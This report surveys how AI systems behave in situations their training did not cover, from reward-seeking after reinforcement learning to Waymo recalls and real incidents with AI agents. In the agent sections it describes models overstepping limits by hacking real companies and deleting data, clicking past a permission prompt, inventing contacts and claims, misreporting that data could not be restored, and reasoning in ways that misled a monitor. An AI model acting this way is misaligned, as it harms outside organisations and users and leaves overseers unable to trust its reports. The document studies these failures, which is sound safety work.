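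In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is a reason not to assume that all such training produces reward-seekers, but it is only weak evidence against the o3 result. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and they warn that a negative result on a new model may just mean that the set-up was poor.

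### When more variety doesn't help

Several recent works suggest that more varied training could make reward-seeking worse, although placing a few coins at random fixed most of the problem in CoinRun.

Training strengthens whatever accompanies a good score, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, and half its answers end with a cheerful summary. Those answers happen to be better, averaging 8 points while the others average 6. A method that strengthens above-average attempts will make cheerful summaries more common, even though the summaries had no effect on the scores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. In its simulations of a very simple learner, traits that didn't affect the reward spread when they accompanied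 good actions and declined when they accompanied bad ones.

When a model trains on a hundred kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets strengthened in about 1% of the training, while working out what the grader is checking can help with every kind. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

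*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. In the model, even if reward-seeking reasoning is very rare at the start, it becomes dominant by the end of training if the tasks are diverse enough. This shows only that the result can follow from plausible assumptions, and the author presents the link with diversity as a hypothesis. The o3 results are consistent with that hypothesis, but they compare different amounts of training and don't isolate the effect of task diversity.

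These predictions are consistent with the coin experiment. Placing the coins randomly helped because it separated the two goals, so running right no longer earned full reward. More layouts with the coin still at the end would have made the agent better at running right without changing its goal. Examples that separate reward-seeking from the developers' intended goal are much harder to construct. Developers can add a task where the old grader would reward the wrong behavior, and correct the grader to reward the right behavior. But a reward-seeker that anticipates the correction will also behave correctly, and score as well as a model that shares the developers' aims.

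Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that more training examples alone will remove reward-seeking. Training against a particular kind of misconduct might teach the model only that graders now penalize it. Researchers would still not know what the model would do where nobody is grading.

The order of training may also matter. Some of Brown and Young's agents trained on one object and then another, and still favoured features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned much less about what was new in the second. For example, an agent that learned to find red crosses and then black crosses would tend to value crosses even more and take little notice of black. Brown and Young could predict an agent's choices fairly well from its training history, using a model with only a few adjustable numbers. They did this only in simple mazes, and nobody has shown that it works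 for the long, many-stage training of a language model.

### Does good conduct carry over?

Developers also train models directly to behave well, and hope they will do so even in situations the developers never thought of. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' misconduct then fell to about zero in a test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why.

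Training on cases that resembled the test was less useful, because it improved the score on that test but not on separate audits of the model's behaviour. One would expect this if the model had learned a rule as narrow as "behave well in stories like this one", which scores perfectly on the training cases, just as running right did in CoinRun.

OpenAI also found evidence that good behaviour can spread. It used reinforcement learning to train a model on realistic conversations about subjects such as health, education and law, which tested traits like honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare under pressure. Compared with a model given the same amount of training without these conversations, it did better on more than 80% of over 50 separate tests. This figure doesn't show how large the improvements were.

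In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey added that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training carry over and others don't, and Lindsey was describing what often happens. The experiments suggest that training on reasons and varied examples transfers better than practice on the test. But they can't show how a model will act in every unfamiliar situation, and, as with any test of conduct, a reward-seeking model would also do well on them if it detected signs that it was being graded.

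Researchers could check this with Højmark and colleagues' method. They would take a model that has learned to behave well, train one copy on documents in which graders reward misconduct, and see whether that copy still keeps its promises.

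## The road record of driverless cars

Evidence from driverless cars differs from experimental evidence because nobody plans the surprises and a wrong response can injure people. Companies, regulators and accident investigators also document much of what happens. Most of the recent record concerns Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, which operates in 15 US cities, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

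### Stopping, asking and staying away

Many times a second, a driverless car's software detects the objects around the car, sorts them into types such as pedestrians and traffic cones, predicts where each will move, and plans a path between them. Engineers train much of this software on examples and write other parts by hand.

When the car can't continue as planned, it performs a fallback manoeuvre, which usually means slowing, stopping or pulling over. The manoeuvre should end in what SAE J3016, the industry's standard for driving automation, calls a minimal risk condition. A level 4 car has to reach that condition by itself, whereas a level 3 car may rely on a person who is ready to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith repeats an argument he has made for four years, that the standard should set a minimum for what counts as such a condition. He thinks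 a car that simply pauses in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

When its software is uncertain, a car can also request remote assistance from human staff, who might confirm that a traffic light is out. The car still drives itself while it waits for their answer.

The company also limits where and when its cars may drive. It can keep them off freeways, or off certain roads during heavy rain. These limits keep a car out of a difficult situation only if somebody predicted where that situation would occur.

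### Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber was developing killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A person sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

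The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough for the car to stop. But its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. Its label for her switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Whenever the label changed, the software ignored her earlier movements when predicting where she would go next, so it repeatedly failed to detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

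With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake needlessly. After the delay, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. Uber relied on the operator for emergency braking and had the manufacturer's automatic braking system switched off whenever its own software was driving. The operator had been looking at a phone. The investigators named this distraction as the probable cause and also criticized Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators.

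The car failed while acting. Like MYCIN, it depended on a competent person to catch its errors, but in this case the person wasn't watching. The situation was new to the software, although people cross roads outside crosswalks every day.

An unusual crash ended Cruise's driverless service in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over while she was still underneath. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, found that the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash.

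In the recall report it filed that November for 950 cars, Cruise said the software had mistaken the crash for a collision at the side of the car. The software was supposed to clear the lane after some collisions, which is sensible if the car has only scraped another vehicle, but after this one the car should have stayed where it was. The car had detected that something was wrong, but the fallback manoeuvre meant to make it fail safely did the additional harm.

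Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few human drivers would ever have such an accident, since nobody drives that far in a lifetime. But an event that rare would happen about 3 to 27 times in 270 million miles, the distance Waymo's fleet has covered. The designers of a large fleet therefore can't dismiss a situation just because almost no driver has faced it.

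### Too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune reported that some Waymo cars stopped in front of the dark lights with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of intersections and forced drivers to swerve around them. One resident saw five of the cars crowding a single intersection. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

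According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's cars treat an intersection with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. But a car would occasionally send remote staff a request to confirm its choice, a precaution from the early days of the service. With so many lights out, Waymo says, the requests came faster than the staff could answer them, and some cars waited in the street.

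A rise in requests for help can quickly stop most of a fleet, even if no individual car malfunctions. Suppose 600 cars share 20 assistants, who each answer one question a minute. If every car asks once an hour, about ten questions arrive per minute and the staff keep up easily. If every car instead has a question after each ten minutes of driving, the staff can still answer only 20 a minute, which is enough to keep about 200 cars moving. The other 400 are stopped in the road, waiting about 20 minutes for each answer. These numbers are invented, and Waymo has not said how many requests it received that day.

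Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of stopped robotaxis could block the roads.

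Smith said the outage might also have cut the cars' wireless connections, or the cars might have rejected every suggestion the staff made. Waymo's account supports a third explanation from Smith, that companies lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. Some of the stranded cars were blocking each other, so the staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. Software that treats each car as a separate case would make that difficult.

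Each waiting car was doing roughly what a cautious designer would want, and stopping would have been safe in an empty car park. On a crowded street during an emergency, stopping itself caused harm. In the experiments on robots that ask for help, a person was available to answer every question, and Waymo's precaution relied on much the same assumption.

The blackout was therefore new for the fleet but not for any one car. It was also foreseeable, since Waymo says the same precaution had worked during smaller outages. Its remedy was to send the cars information about regional outages so that they could proceed "more decisively". This should mean fewer questions and shorter queues, but the cars will also make more decisions without help, including wrong ones.

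### Water that the car had detected

The flood case began on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, according to Quartz (2026). The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove into it, according to Waymo's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026). Manufacturers must file this form with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety.

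Waymo identified the defect: on faster roads, its cars tended to slow for such water but not stop. The recall covered 3,791 cars. Waymo owns the cars and can change their software or instructions remotely, so a recall of this kind doesn't usually involve taking them to a garage.

Like the software agents that recognized a problem and carried on anyway, the car detected the danger but responded poorly. Floods are rare for most drivers, but the car's software had a category for impassable water and classified this water as possibly impassable. Slowing down is a reasonable response to a puddle, and stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind. That may be why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it, though Waymo's filing doesn't give the reason.

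On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving when and where fast roads were more likely to flood. This made the cars less likely to meet deep water but didn't change what they would do if they met it. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still missing and told Waymo to amend its report.

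### Closed lanes, from Phoenix to the freeway ban

By then Waymo's cars had also begun driving into roadworks. The company reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a freeway ramp in Phoenix and entered construction zones planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to deal with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 cars. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that none of the 13 events caused a collision or an injury.

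Waymo said the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The failure in Phoenix fits the first cause, because the cars kept driving at speed as if the road were open.

The Bay Area cars are harder to classify. If some of them recognized the closed lane and entered it to avoid another hazard, they broke one limit to get around that hazard, which is closer to improvising. The filing contains no evidence that their behaviour fitted some other goal, so it doesn't support calling this goal misgeneralization, even though the cars steered competently between the cones. Engineers may also have set the priorities by hand, which would make this an ordinary design error.

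Waymo described the remedy only in general terms in the first version of this filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June. In the amended version of 2 July, it explained that new software recognizes construction zones better, ranks them higher among hazards, and slows the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles in these zones and gave the remote staff more ways to help. It started installing the software on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

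The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, taken from the new recall documents. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (quoted in Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026). Three days later, three more cars on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

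The day after that, a Waymo car came upon a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them, often so that somebody can clear debris ahead. The Waymo car tried to get past them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. To return, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo restricted its freeway service in other states too,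 but planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The freeway problem had no final remedy yet. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.

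### Rare events and repairs that did not last

School buses provide a clearer test of whether novelty is to blame, because they are on the road every school day. US drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo admitted in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that some of its cars had stopped, or begun to stop, and then driven on before the bus turned off its lights or retracted the arm.

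The cars had noticed the bus and begun to respond correctly, so this too was failing while acting. In both this case and that of the hidden police officer, the car first obeyed an instruction to stop, but apparently had trouble continuing to treat it as valid.

Waymo finished updating the affected cars in November 2025. A year later, the regulator opened a query into whether the repair had worked (Coglianese, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents it was examining happened after the update.

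The recalls cover different numbers of cars:

| Problem | Recall filed | Cars | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting off beside a stopped school bus | December 2025 | 3,067 | Software, complete in November 2025 |
| Driving into flood water on fast roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | Limits on driving, with a final remedy to follow |
| Entering freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | Software, complete on 29 June |
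| Entering closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | Still in development |
| Not staying stopped for hand signals | November 2026 | 4,488 | Software, complete on 6 November |

The two November recalls seem to cover Waymo's whole driverless fleet, which had grown, while the June recall covered only cars with fifth-generation software that could drive on freeways. The rising numbers are therefore not evidence that the cars were getting worse. Press reports round these figures differently, and some give the 2,895 cars in the school-bus query as "nearly 3,000", which is easy to confuse with the figure for the original recall.

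Koopman argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the June recall is the third time a hurried repair led to further incidents and then a recall, after the flooded roads and the school buses. Koopman says a company that put safety first would have investigated thoroughly after the first construction-zone event, on 11 April, instead of waiting for five more. A single missed closure may not have looked like a pattern at the time, and Koopman acknowledges that Waymo has not said what it did that week. But the return of the closed-lane problem in October supports the wider criticism of hurried repairs.

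Hogan is more hopeful in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*. Hogan thinks the cars handle ordinary roads very well but struggle because driving is partly social. Drivers wave each other through, read faces and decide among themselves who goes first when the traffic lights fail. Such situations vary endlessly, and Hogan expects Waymo to solve them one by one, much as people do.

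The comparison with people is less favourable than it sounds. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California, and was confused by the first one. But Hogan could tell from the police car swerving with its lights on that the police didn't want anyone to pass, and responded cautiously without any practice, slowing down and staying behind it. The Waymo car seems to have treated the police cars as slow traffic to overtake. It used its driving skills to keep going, which makes this the clearest case in Waymo's record of improvising outside the limits. However, a simple failure to recognize the police would look the same from outside.

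Few of these situations were new. Roadworks and school buses are common, and Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company offered public rides there in November 2025. A car can still meet a combination that its training hardly covered, such as a lane closure with an unusual pattern of cones. The repeated failures suggest that the repairs fixed the cases that had already gone wrong more reliably than they made the cars follow the general rule, which is to stay out of a closed road.

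### A good average and a shared fault

Judging safety from a list of incidents requires knowing how far the cars drove. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

This is strong evidence that learned systems do not break down as soon as something unexpected happens. City streets are full of small surprises, such as a door opening or a cyclist on the wrong side, and no car could have such a record if it handled them badly. Waymo did the analysis itself, which calls for some caution. But companies have had to report crashes of driverless cars to the regulator since 2021, so outsiders can check much of the underlying data.

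The average is much less informative about failures that affect many cars at once. Suppose a city has 1,000 human drivers, each with a one in a thousand chance of getting stuck on any given day. On average, one gets stuck per day. If they get stuck independently, the chance that ten or more do so on the same day is less than one in a million. Suppose instead that the city has 1,000 driverless cars with the same software flaw, which stops all of them on one day in a thousand and none on the other days. The average is still one per day, but about once every three years all 1,000 cars block the streets on the same day.

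Waymo's cars resemble the second group because they run largely the same software. A recall form lists the percentage of the cars that have the defect. That figure might be 1% for a badly made part, but Waymo entered 100% for both the flood and the construction-zone recalls.

Of the 13 entries into construction zones that led to the June recall, 12 happened on just two days. Several cars probably came to the same closures and made the same mistake. The cars run copies of the same program, so if one misreads a closure, the next to arrive is likely to misread it too. Human drivers can also follow each other past a confusing sign, but they differ in eyesight, experience and caution, so some would normally notice the closure.

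Sharing software also has the advantage that a company can update every car quickly. Waymo imposed its flood restrictions on the whole fleet within a day and installed the June software in two weeks. Nobody can retrain every human driver in a city that quickly. But if a repair is incomplete, the same flaw remains in every car.

The crash rate also counts only one kind of harm. The blackout mostly held people up and might have delayed an ambulance. The flooded car was empty, and the cars in closed lanes hit nobody. None of these events affects an injury-crash rate. That is partly reassuring, because many failures so far have done little harm, but a car driving at speed among construction workers can be dangerous even if it hits none of them.

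A record of 270 million miles is still short for judging the rarest and worst outcomes. A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so human drivers at the national average would have about three deaths in 270 million miles. Such small numbers vary a lot by chance. Waymo's average may also be a poor guide to its safety on freeways, where it had offered public rides for only about eight months of the period.

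### Missing from the filings

The recall form has a separate field for describing the cause. Waymo left it empty in the flood and construction-zone filings and put what explanation it gave in the description of the defect. That explanation shows that the software ranked its priorities badly, but not whether the ranking came from training or from a rule an engineer wrote. If the ranking came from training, the problem may come back in situations that the new training examples don't cover.

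The filings also omit how the safeguards performed. Waymo told the regulator that it had given remote staff more ways to help a car in a construction zone, but it did not say whether any of the 13 cars had asked for help or how long they drove before somebody intervened. After the blackout, Smith called on the company to explain what had happened and why, including what it did not yet know, and to say when it had made the changes it promised.

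Waymo reported 13 entries into construction zones but not how many zones its cars recognized and avoided over the same weeks, which is the most useful missing number. The failure rate would be about 0.13% if the cars encountered 10,000 zones but 13% if they encountered 100, in which case the freeway ban should probably have come much earlier.

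## The record of AI agents at work in real systems

Companies that run software agents mostly choose what to disclose, whereas driverless-car companies have to report crashes to a regulator, so the record for agents is patchier. It consists of companies' accounts of their own incidents, complaints from users, and a few projects in which researchers gave agents long, loosely defined jobs on the open internet and watched what they did.

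The best-documented cases come from 2026, when several Claude models attacked real organizations during security tests. Their instructions had told them they were in a simulation.

### Exercises with a live connection

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tests its models' hacking skills before release with capture-the-flag exercises. The model gets a fictional scenario and must find a secret (the "flag") on a target machine. In the exercises that went wrong, the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours, without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in the released models.

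In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases:

| Model | Where the exercise got stuck | What the model took the real systems for | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The route it chose led outside the exercise | A simulation | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The target shut down after 24 hours | A simulated copy of the internet | It recognized a real company and stopped |
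| Claude Opus 4.7 | It couldn't find the flag on the intended target | A real company that was part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | It had cut itself off from its target by accident | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget |

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that examine new packages, and the model got into one company's live database. Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user records and deleted an account. The other two models broke into systems unrelated to the exercise.

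All four improvised beyond the limits Anthropic intended, but the early Opus 4.6 first recognized that it could no longer reach its target and tried to abandon the task. The command for doing so failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also looked for the flag elsewhere. Like the Waymo cars that waited for remote staff during the blackout, it depended on something outside itself to stop properly.

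For these models, the unfamiliar situation was a security exercise in which the other side was a real company. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects that its models tend to conclude that they are in one when they are unsure, because in training that conclusion was usually right.

### Evidence that Mythos 5 explained away

Mythos 5 had many chances to discover the error. At one point it wrote that PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack on real people's software, then concluded that the site was probably simulated.

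Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system, while the model in the incident clearly drew that conclusion about 1% of the time. So the model could recognize the signs, unlike the CoinRun agent that had no representation of the coin, but the work it had already done changed how it interpreted the signs.

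Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. It also identified recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could do harm. Earlier Claude models had shown milder forms of both, so the company regards the incidents as more serious cases of known problems rather than a new kind of misalignment.

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), was more lenient. It treated the events as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. Its tools for examining the model's internal state weakly suggested that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down, but Anthropic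 does not consider that evidence conclusive.

Mythos 5's reasoning also misled a monitor. Anthropic tested a program that checks agents' logs afterwards for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. The program flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept writing in its reasoning that nothing was real. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the program flagged about half.

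Anthropic also reports that it looked for coordination between agents, goals beyond the assigned task, and attempts to hide evidence or evade oversight, and found none. A search of 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity. These findings are a company's judgement of its own product, and Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to its transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

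### A wrong goal or a reckless route

One could still read these incidents as goal misgeneralization. In a properly isolated exercise, "find the flag within the exercise" and "find the flag by any route that works" earn the same score, much as reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand wall did in CoinRun training. On the real internet, the two goals can lead to different actions, and what these models did fit the second.

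Anthropic's researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents, changed one thing, and watched what happened next. These reruns allow a rough test, because a model pursuing the flag by any route should continue even when it is clear that a system is off limits, while a model pursuing the assigned task carelessly should stop.

| Model | What the researchers added | What the model did |
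|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the site was real | Left the exercise about 45% of the time, the same as without them |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the system was real | Never uploaded the package by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | Acted against it in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | Acted against it in 23%, almost always only by reading |
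| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | Never acted against it |
| Internal research model | Permission to abandon a broken exercise without penalty | Always gave up within four steps of finding its target gone |

The results mostly support Anthropic's reading that the models were pursuing the assigned goal recklessly. The models stopped when someone explicitly stated the limit, and the internal model gave up when it had a proper way to do so. Two of the incidents also do not meet Shah and colleagues' capability requirement, because the target was gone and no model could have found the flag legitimately. The best remaining response was to quit, which one model tried to do during the incident and the other did in the reruns.

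However, the limits only weakly constrained Mythos 5. In reruns with signs that the site was real, it acknowledged that the target might be real 88% of the time, compared with 11% otherwise, but it went ahead just as often. In another experiment, the researchers reminded it that only systems named in the task were in scope. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder had come three steps earlier.

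Some evidence suggests that training on impossible tasks can reduce biased reasoning. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and it earned a reward only if it accepted failure. The other was trained without these tasks and was penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Staff found the second version more usable, so the company chose it, but it now considers leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake. A version trained on a wider set of such tasks later averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5.

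### Similar cases at other companies

OpenAI's case is the best candidate for a model pursuing a goal other than the intended one. According to Fortune (2026), two of its models escaped from a secure test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) adds that OpenAI's agent, unlike Anthropic's, reached the internet without the help of a configuration error. A model that breaks into another company to cheat on a test seems to be pursuing the score rather than the skill the test measures, which would make it a reward-seeker.

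Anthropic's reconstruction of the case offers indirect support. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack and ran eight of its production models in it. None of them attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. Because the simulation used another company's models in a much simpler setting, the result shows that such training can produce the behaviour, but not that it did so at OpenAI.

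Google's case ended better. In May 2026, Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a test by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI systems' hacking skills. In The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026), Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, says that the model misidentified the three websites as within the scope of its test, and stopped in each case when it recognized that the companies were real. By her account, Gemini improvised beyond its limits and then stopped as it should have, but only after it had entered the companies' systems.

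An agent that stops once when it should may not do so reliably. Anthropic's internal research model also stopped when it recognized a real company, but when researchers restarted it from that point, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of reruns. Three stops out of three are more encouraging, though nobody outside Google can tell how much of that was luck.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, also after a configuration error. In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". The statement didn't establish whether the model noticed that its target was real, so the case is hard to classify more precisely than as a model going outside its limits.

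Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately give agents access to the open internet and switch off some safety filters. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. Its *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", which a mistaken connection can't explain. One of the models in these tests was Mythos 5. Anthropic points out that isolating test environments properly would have prevented its own incidents, but many useful agents need the internet to do their jobs.

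### A deleted database

An earlier case, from July 2025, involved a customer of the company Replit. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He wrote on social media that he had told the agent to change nothing without permission, and that it then deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

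Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He focused on missing barriers, saying the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Lemkin complained mainly that the agent had ignored a clear instruction. Both concerns are reasonable, but a barrier works even when the agent ignores instructions.

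The agent said it had seen empty results from the database and "panicked". A language model composes such an explanation afterwards, so it is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. Still, deleting the records did not help finish the app or serve any other apparent goal. The agent failed while acting, and it also broke a limit on what it was allowed to do. Its false statement about restoring the data could have done as much harm as the deletion if Lemkin had believed it.

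### Sixteen goals in the AI Village

In the AI Village, a project of AI Digest, each agent has its own computer, internet access, an email account and a group chat with the other agents. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky reviews nine months in which 19 models pursued 16 open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity or finding readers for a blog.

The agents often improvised within the limits. With some help from people in the chat, they raised about $2,000 for charity and got 23 people to come to a live event in a park. Later, with no people in the chat, they recruited 39 participants for an experiment they had designed, though the experiment had no control group.

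They also kept going after their work had gone wrong. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people while organizing the event. The other agents believed the list was real, and all of them lost more than eight hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept clicking in the wrong place and decided its computer was faulty. It recorded these supposed faults in its memory, which made it expect more of them, and spent two weeks convinced it was trapped. It eventually published a plea for help with a problem that didn't exist.

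Other agents went beyond the limits. While promoting a poverty-reduction website and a word game, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities. Only a few dozen arrived, because the other addresses didn't exist. The false claims served the assigned goal of winning users, so these agents too pursued an assigned goal recklessly.

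o3 and GPT-5 tended to neglect their assigned goals and work on spreadsheets, sometimes for weeks. This looks more like pursuing a different goal than anything in the Claude incidents does. But the agents may only have turned to spreadsheets when they didn't know how to continue, and nobody ran an experiment that could distinguish between these explanations.

AI Digest also searched for deliberate deception in 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning. It found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. The total number of false claims was higher, because agents often made them without expressing any such intention.

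Tekofsky calls the results "existence proofs" and warns against generalizing from them. Each model ran as a single copy with one memory, so Gemini's two weeks may have had more to do with its notes than with the model. By the end of 2025, newer versions from the same companies no longer showed several of these failures.

### The CRUX trials

CRUX, a group of researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry, watches agents do one long task at a time and studies the logs. In its first trial, described in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, CRUX asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent took 45 minutes to write a simple app for breathing exercises, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days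 later. The trial cost about $1,000. The agent spent $25 of that on building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had made a decision. It also found ways to lower its costs without anyone suggesting it.

In practice runs, a permission prompt sometimes blocked one of the agent's commands. The agent took a screenshot, found the "Allow" button and clicked it. This improvisation was within the agent's limits only because the researchers had given it broad control over the computer. On an employer's machine, the same click might override someone's decision.

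Apple's form also required a phone number. The agent made one up, although it could have asked the researchers. Apple's review didn't catch this, and the researchers found it only when they reread the logs. The agent needed help unnecessarily only once, when it lost track of login details they had already given it.

The instructions may have encouraged the agent to invent a number. Kapoor and colleagues had told it that they would count unnecessary requests for help, but that some requests were fine. Inventing a number let the agent submit the form without adding to the count. The agent was still pursuing its assigned goal, and the harm was slight, but it exceeded its limits to reach that goal.

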